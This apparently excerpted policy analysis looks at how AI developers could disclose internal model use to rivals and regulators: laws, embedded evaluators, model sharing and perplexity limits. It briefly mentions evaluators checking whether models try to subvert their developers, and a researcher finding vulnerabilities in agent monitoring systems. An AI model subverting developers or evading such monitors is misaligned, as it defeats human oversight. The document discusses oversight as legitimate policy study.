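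| Human gating | B may learn that A still checks its AI systems' work | B may learn that A has stopped |
| Methods | A can no longer build a lead on a secret method | B can use the methods to go faster |

Developer A's gating looks safest to reveal, because it gives rival B almost no information about A's position in the race, and rivals who know they are close may drop precautions. The disclosure would still be bad news for B if A has loosened its checks.

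Anything A tells the public also reaches B. A can safely tell more to a regulator or an embedded evaluator who promises confidentiality, but then B learns nothing. In the rumour game, A would keep its own checks only if it believed there was at least a two in three chance that B was keeping its gating, and a false rumour lowered A's estimate to 57%. If B had sent a regulator a confidential report that week showing that people still reviewed every change, A's estimate would have stayed at 57%, and A would still have loosened its checks.

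Now suppose the regulator inspects B and announces the result. If the inspection always confirms developers that kept their gating and wrongly confirms one in four of those that did not, a confirmation raises A's estimate that B kept its gating to 84%, and A keeps its checks. In this example, A would keep its checks even if the inspection wrongly confirmed up to two in three. If the regulator only repeats what B wrote, and B would have written the same after loosening its gating, A learns nothing.

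Confidential reports can also reduce the pressure to race by helping a regulator catch and fine developers that loosen their checks. If A trusts the regulator to do this, A doesn't need to be told anything about B. So far, regulators have little power to catch or fine such developers.

### What the law requires

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, compares the rules on internal models as of January 2026. California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York has the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act works together with a Code of Practice that developers can sign. Charnock and colleagues give the EU's deadlines for reporting incidents.

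| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover internal use? | Probably, once a company puts a model to work in its own systems | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers |
| Regular reports on internal use | Only a general safety framework while a model stays internal | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

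Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these rules:

- **Unclear scope.** Both state laws require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The EU exempts systems built purely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this should not cover research that speeds up commercial AI development, but nobody has tested the boundary.
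- **Fixed assessments of changing systems.** A company might assess a model in January and then train it further and connect it to new tools every day in February. By March the model could be far more capable, but the company itself decides whether any single change is large enough to report.
- **Missing information.** The quarterly reports contain summaries instead of test results, and neither state has an independent way to verify them. New York makes large developers register but does not ask them to list their internal models, and California has no register. A regulator can hardly ask for documents about a model it has never heard of.

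These laws change little for competitors. California's officials may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not provide for sharing them with rivals. Large developers must publish their frameworks for managing risks, including risks from internal use, but rivals cannot learn from these whether a developer keeps its commitments. The commitments may also be weak. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework, which is separate from its own safety policy, contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

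A federal law might also replace the state rules. Calvin says a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law. Amodei has since written that a federal bill should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, as Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Kwon and Casper suggest requiring developers to submit the underlying test data and keep logs that officials can inspect. They point out that American nuclear regulators have on-site inspectors with access to monitoring data. Officials with such access could publish a short finding, for example that a company's engineers still review all changes to training code, and a rival would have some reason to believe it.

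### What developers could report themselves

Charnock and colleagues sort the information developers should disclose into four categories:

- **Capabilities**, such as how internal models compare with public ones, their scores on tests of AI research, and the share of the computing power for running models that goes to internal ones.
- **Usage**, which includes the tasks the models do and how much human review their work gets.
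- **Safety mitigations**, such as monitoring systems, and whether the company has tried to get a model to fool them.
- **Governance**, including which uses the company forbids and who has access.

They suggest starting with four questions that developers could answer with little effort. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond to them? How do its internal models differ from its public ones? What safeguards apply to the internal models? What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? Developers would answer every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change in how they use internal models.

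An answer to the question about human review would do most to reassure a rival, provided it included the method. At the software company studied by He and colleagues, humans approved about half of pull requests without comment, so a developer could report a high share of reviewed changes even if much of the review was very cursory. But Charnock and colleagues say that more detailed data, such as the number of defects reviewers found, might have to stay in private reports because it could expose gaps in oversight. Rivals would then remain uncertain about how thorough the review was.

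Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure can intensify competition. If a developer revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal use, competitors might do the same. They recommend publishing such figures only in rough form, or giving them to regulators in confidence. They consider the remaining risk minimal because more transparency improves outside oversight of safety. But better oversight of one developer doesn't make a rival less likely to speed up when it sees that developer moving computing power to research.

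Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer can also use published governance reports to justify its own rules by pointing to a competitor with weaker ones.

Outsiders also cannot check a report without access to the company. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement stays on record and could cause them trouble later. That risk deters a developer less if it expects to automate its research within a year, since it might care more about the lead it gained than about a later scandal. Even if reports are honest, a developer with a research acceleration of 2 could gain three extra months of progress in the 90 days between them.

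### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. These embedded evaluators would work inside the developers, where they could see unreleased models and how they are used.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues for this access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers used to get a model shortly before its release, too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that evaluators check specific safety claims and publish the results. It warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too little access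 or too few resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR researchers employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will check four claims:

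- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and plans a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers understand what happens inside their models.

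OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but it cannot do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information, though it can report a refusal to confirm. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of employee-level access. He blames the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property.

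These assessments may show whether OpenAI's models behave well. But a worried rival most needs to know whether OpenAI's staff still check the research that AI systems do and whether OpenAI has sped up. Apollo's four claims and METR's two projects provide little information about either, though an evaluator with enough access could check both.

Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. He is probably right about unknown dangers, which could be anywhere. A specific claim about gating, such as that a person reviewed every change to the training code, is much easier to check. If 5% of the changes had skipped review, evaluators who examined 60 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% had skipped it, they would need to examine about 300 for the same chance. A small team could do this every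 month, provided it got a complete list of changes and could tell whether reviewers had read them or just clicked "approve". Even a single outsider can find problems. Charnock and colleagues report that METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November gives some idea of what evaluators might tell rivals. It began before the September pledge and is separate from it, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. Among other things, competitors learned that:

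- Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*
- METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty, and saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).
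- AI mostly assisted Anthropic's researchers rather than working on its own.

Most of this concerns capability and speed, the information most likely to make a rival hurry. Only the last point concerns human involvement, and rivals cannot learn from it how carefully people check the work. Anthropic's redactions kept its methods secret, but according to Infobae they also mean the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

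The assessors made Anthropic's own statements more precise. In its August risk report, the company had told the public only that AI had not yet doubled its research speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the best estimate of the speedup just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. Rivals who read only the public version would not have learned how close the estimate was to 2.

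A study that takes 11 weeks, as METR's did, is too slow to catch a developer that speeds up in secret for three months. Restraint can break down in Fudenberg and Koh's fixed-lag game when the lag is too long, so a permanent team reporting monthly would help more than a thorough annual study.

An assessor that works at several companies could report on all of them at once, which no single developer can do. Charnock and colleagues mention a joint risk report from May 2026, for which METR examined the strongest internal models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. With similar access, METR could state each month that all four companies still have people review every change to their training code, without ranking the companies or publishing scores. Each company would then know that none of the others had loosened this check. But if METR did not make the statement one month, every company that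 had kept the check would know that at least one other had not.

### Opening internal models to rivals

A 2026 proposal called internal model transparency would change the incentive to hide progress. It would require a developer to let researchers at competing companies use a model as soon as the developer used it internally. Companies now restrict rivals' access. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI staff were using Anthropic's coding agent shortly before the launch of GPT-5.

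In the example where A secretly doubled its research speed in January, required sharing would have given B the same tool from the first day. If B used it as well as A did, A would have gained no lead. Developers would also have less reason to build better research models, since their rivals could use them for free. Suppose such a model costs 10 to build and is worth 15 to each company that uses it. If A keeps it, A gains 5 and B gains nothing. If A has to share it, A still gains 5, but B gains 15, leaving A 10 behind.

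However, A still gains 5 by building the model in the example, so it would stop only if it cared more about its rank than its profit. A could also sell the model to customers, and coding models already bring in a lot of money.

Sharing A's model would probably speed up the whole industry in the short run. If A's research ran at double speed and two other developers worked at ordinary speed, the average would rise from 1.33 to 2 times ordinary speed once all three had the model. More companies would then be near the frontier, and any agreement to slow down would need more of them to sign. Having three close developers instead of one clear leader could also be more dangerous if rivals cut precautions when they know they are close.

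Supporters say the rule would be easy to enforce, because an inspector would only have to confirm that a model in internal use is also available to competitors. But the inspector would first need to know which models a company uses internally, information that Kwon and Casper find regulators lack. A company might also offer rivals a weaker version or charge a prohibitive price. Rivals could copy the model by training their own on its answers, as they can with models on sale. But the rule could also let outside researchers test dangerous models earlier. If safety teams at Anthropic or Google DeepMind had been able to use OpenAI's unreleased model before the Hugging Face breach, they might have noticed problems that OpenAI missed.

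### Publishing every method

*AI 2040*, a plan by the AI Futures Project, goes further by proposing "total research transparency", under which developers would immediately tell the public about every algorithmic innovation. A company could no longer build a hidden lead on a secret method, and researchers everywhere could work out how to make the same kind of system safe. The plan assumes an international agreement that also controls data centres and AI training.

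Without a permission requirement for large training runs, total research transparency would be close to the worst form of disclosure. Anthropic redacted METR's report to avoid giving other developers a roadmap, and total transparency would require it to publish one. Anyone with enough chips could use the methods, and publication couldn't be undone. With the requirement in place, publication is less risky, because a developer that is behind could know every method and still be unable to do a large training run without permission.

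Checking whether a company had revealed all its methods would be very hard, because a method can be a single idea in a researcher's head. Inspectors might find some secrets indirectly. If they knew how much computing power a company had used and which methods were public, a model much better than expected would suggest the company had withheld something. But better data could also explain the difference, and inspectors would notice it only after the model existed.

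### A common limit on pretraining

OpenAI has already published one measure of its internal progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) in a text. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

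OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The scores and abilities below come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts each score into the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave the correct token.

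| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not reached, but Pachocki expects new abilities |

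Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until their ability to monitor AI reaches a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading models' step-by-step reasoning. He does not specify the first limit, which others would follow. He wants agreement soon because AI could bring a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and he doubts that safety work would keep up.

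Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thinks shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify this. Unlike a single leak, regular figures from every developer would let each one repeatedly check whether the others were slowing down as they approached the limit, and such checks can sustain mutual restraint.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because Microsoft had OpenAI's test data and splits text into tokens in the same way. Anthropic had published nothing comparable, and Mowshowitz thinks securities law may prevent it from doing so until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ends. It is encouraging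 that Microsoft followed OpenAI's example quickly, but Microsoft was not close to the leading developers, so it revealed less by publishing than one of them would.

Comparing scores across developers is harder. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score. Suppose OpenAI splits a file into 1,000 tokens and its model scores 0.76 per token, for a total of 760. If another company's model predicts the same file equally well but splits it into 1,300 tokens, its total is also 760, but its score is 0.58. That company would seem to have crossed a limit of 0.68 although its model is no better. Microsoft suggests dividing the total by the size of the file instead, which would give both companies the same result.

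Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable. Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses that Pachocki himself names, including that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model without changing its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, score about the same on OpenAI's own graph. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. A developer that reached the limit could move computing power to reinforcement learning, much as OpenAI moved it to other research when it paused work on Astra. So the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal may matter more than perplexity.

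A limit also does not slow a developer that is still far below it. Two companies could race towards it at full speed and each arrive with plans for what to do next.

Perplexity has an advantage for verification. An embedded evaluator could run the model on text the developer had never seen and publish one number, without learning how the developer trained the model. Using unseen text would make it much harder to cheat by training on the test data. The evaluator would still have to make sure the developer wasn't hiding a better model.

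### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Does it show rivals that they are close? | Does it spread methods? | Does it speed up laggards? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to regulators | No | No | No | Not under current law |
| Public reports by developers | Yes, if they cover capabilities | A little | A little | Not without access |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on what they publish | Little, if they can redact | Little | Partly |
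| Sharing internal models | Yes | Some, through copying | Yes | Only if they know which models exist |
| Publishing every method | Largely | Yes | Yes, unless an agreement limits computing power | Hardly |
| Common limits | Yes | No | A little | Yes, if an evaluator runs the test |

None of these measures currently binds Chinese developers as a group. Supporters of sharing internal models argue that a rule for American companies would still help, because the main race is among them. Sharing could later become part of a deal with China, which might accept because those who are behind gain most from it. The United States would then have to find out whether Chinese companies were hiding better models. Hindustan Times questions whether developers of open-weight models would accept a common cap, and many of the strongest such models are Chinese.

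Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average. If American developers stopped at a shared limit and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the Americans could wait about seven months before the Chinese reached it. The wait would be shorter if Chinese developers had better models that they had not released. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he supports bills to tighten chip export controls. But he considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead.

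Publishing methods or sharing internal models would shorten the seven-month American lead, because Chinese developers could use what they learned to catch up. A monthly statement that American engineers still review their AI systems' code would not help anyone build a better model, so it would not shorten the lead.
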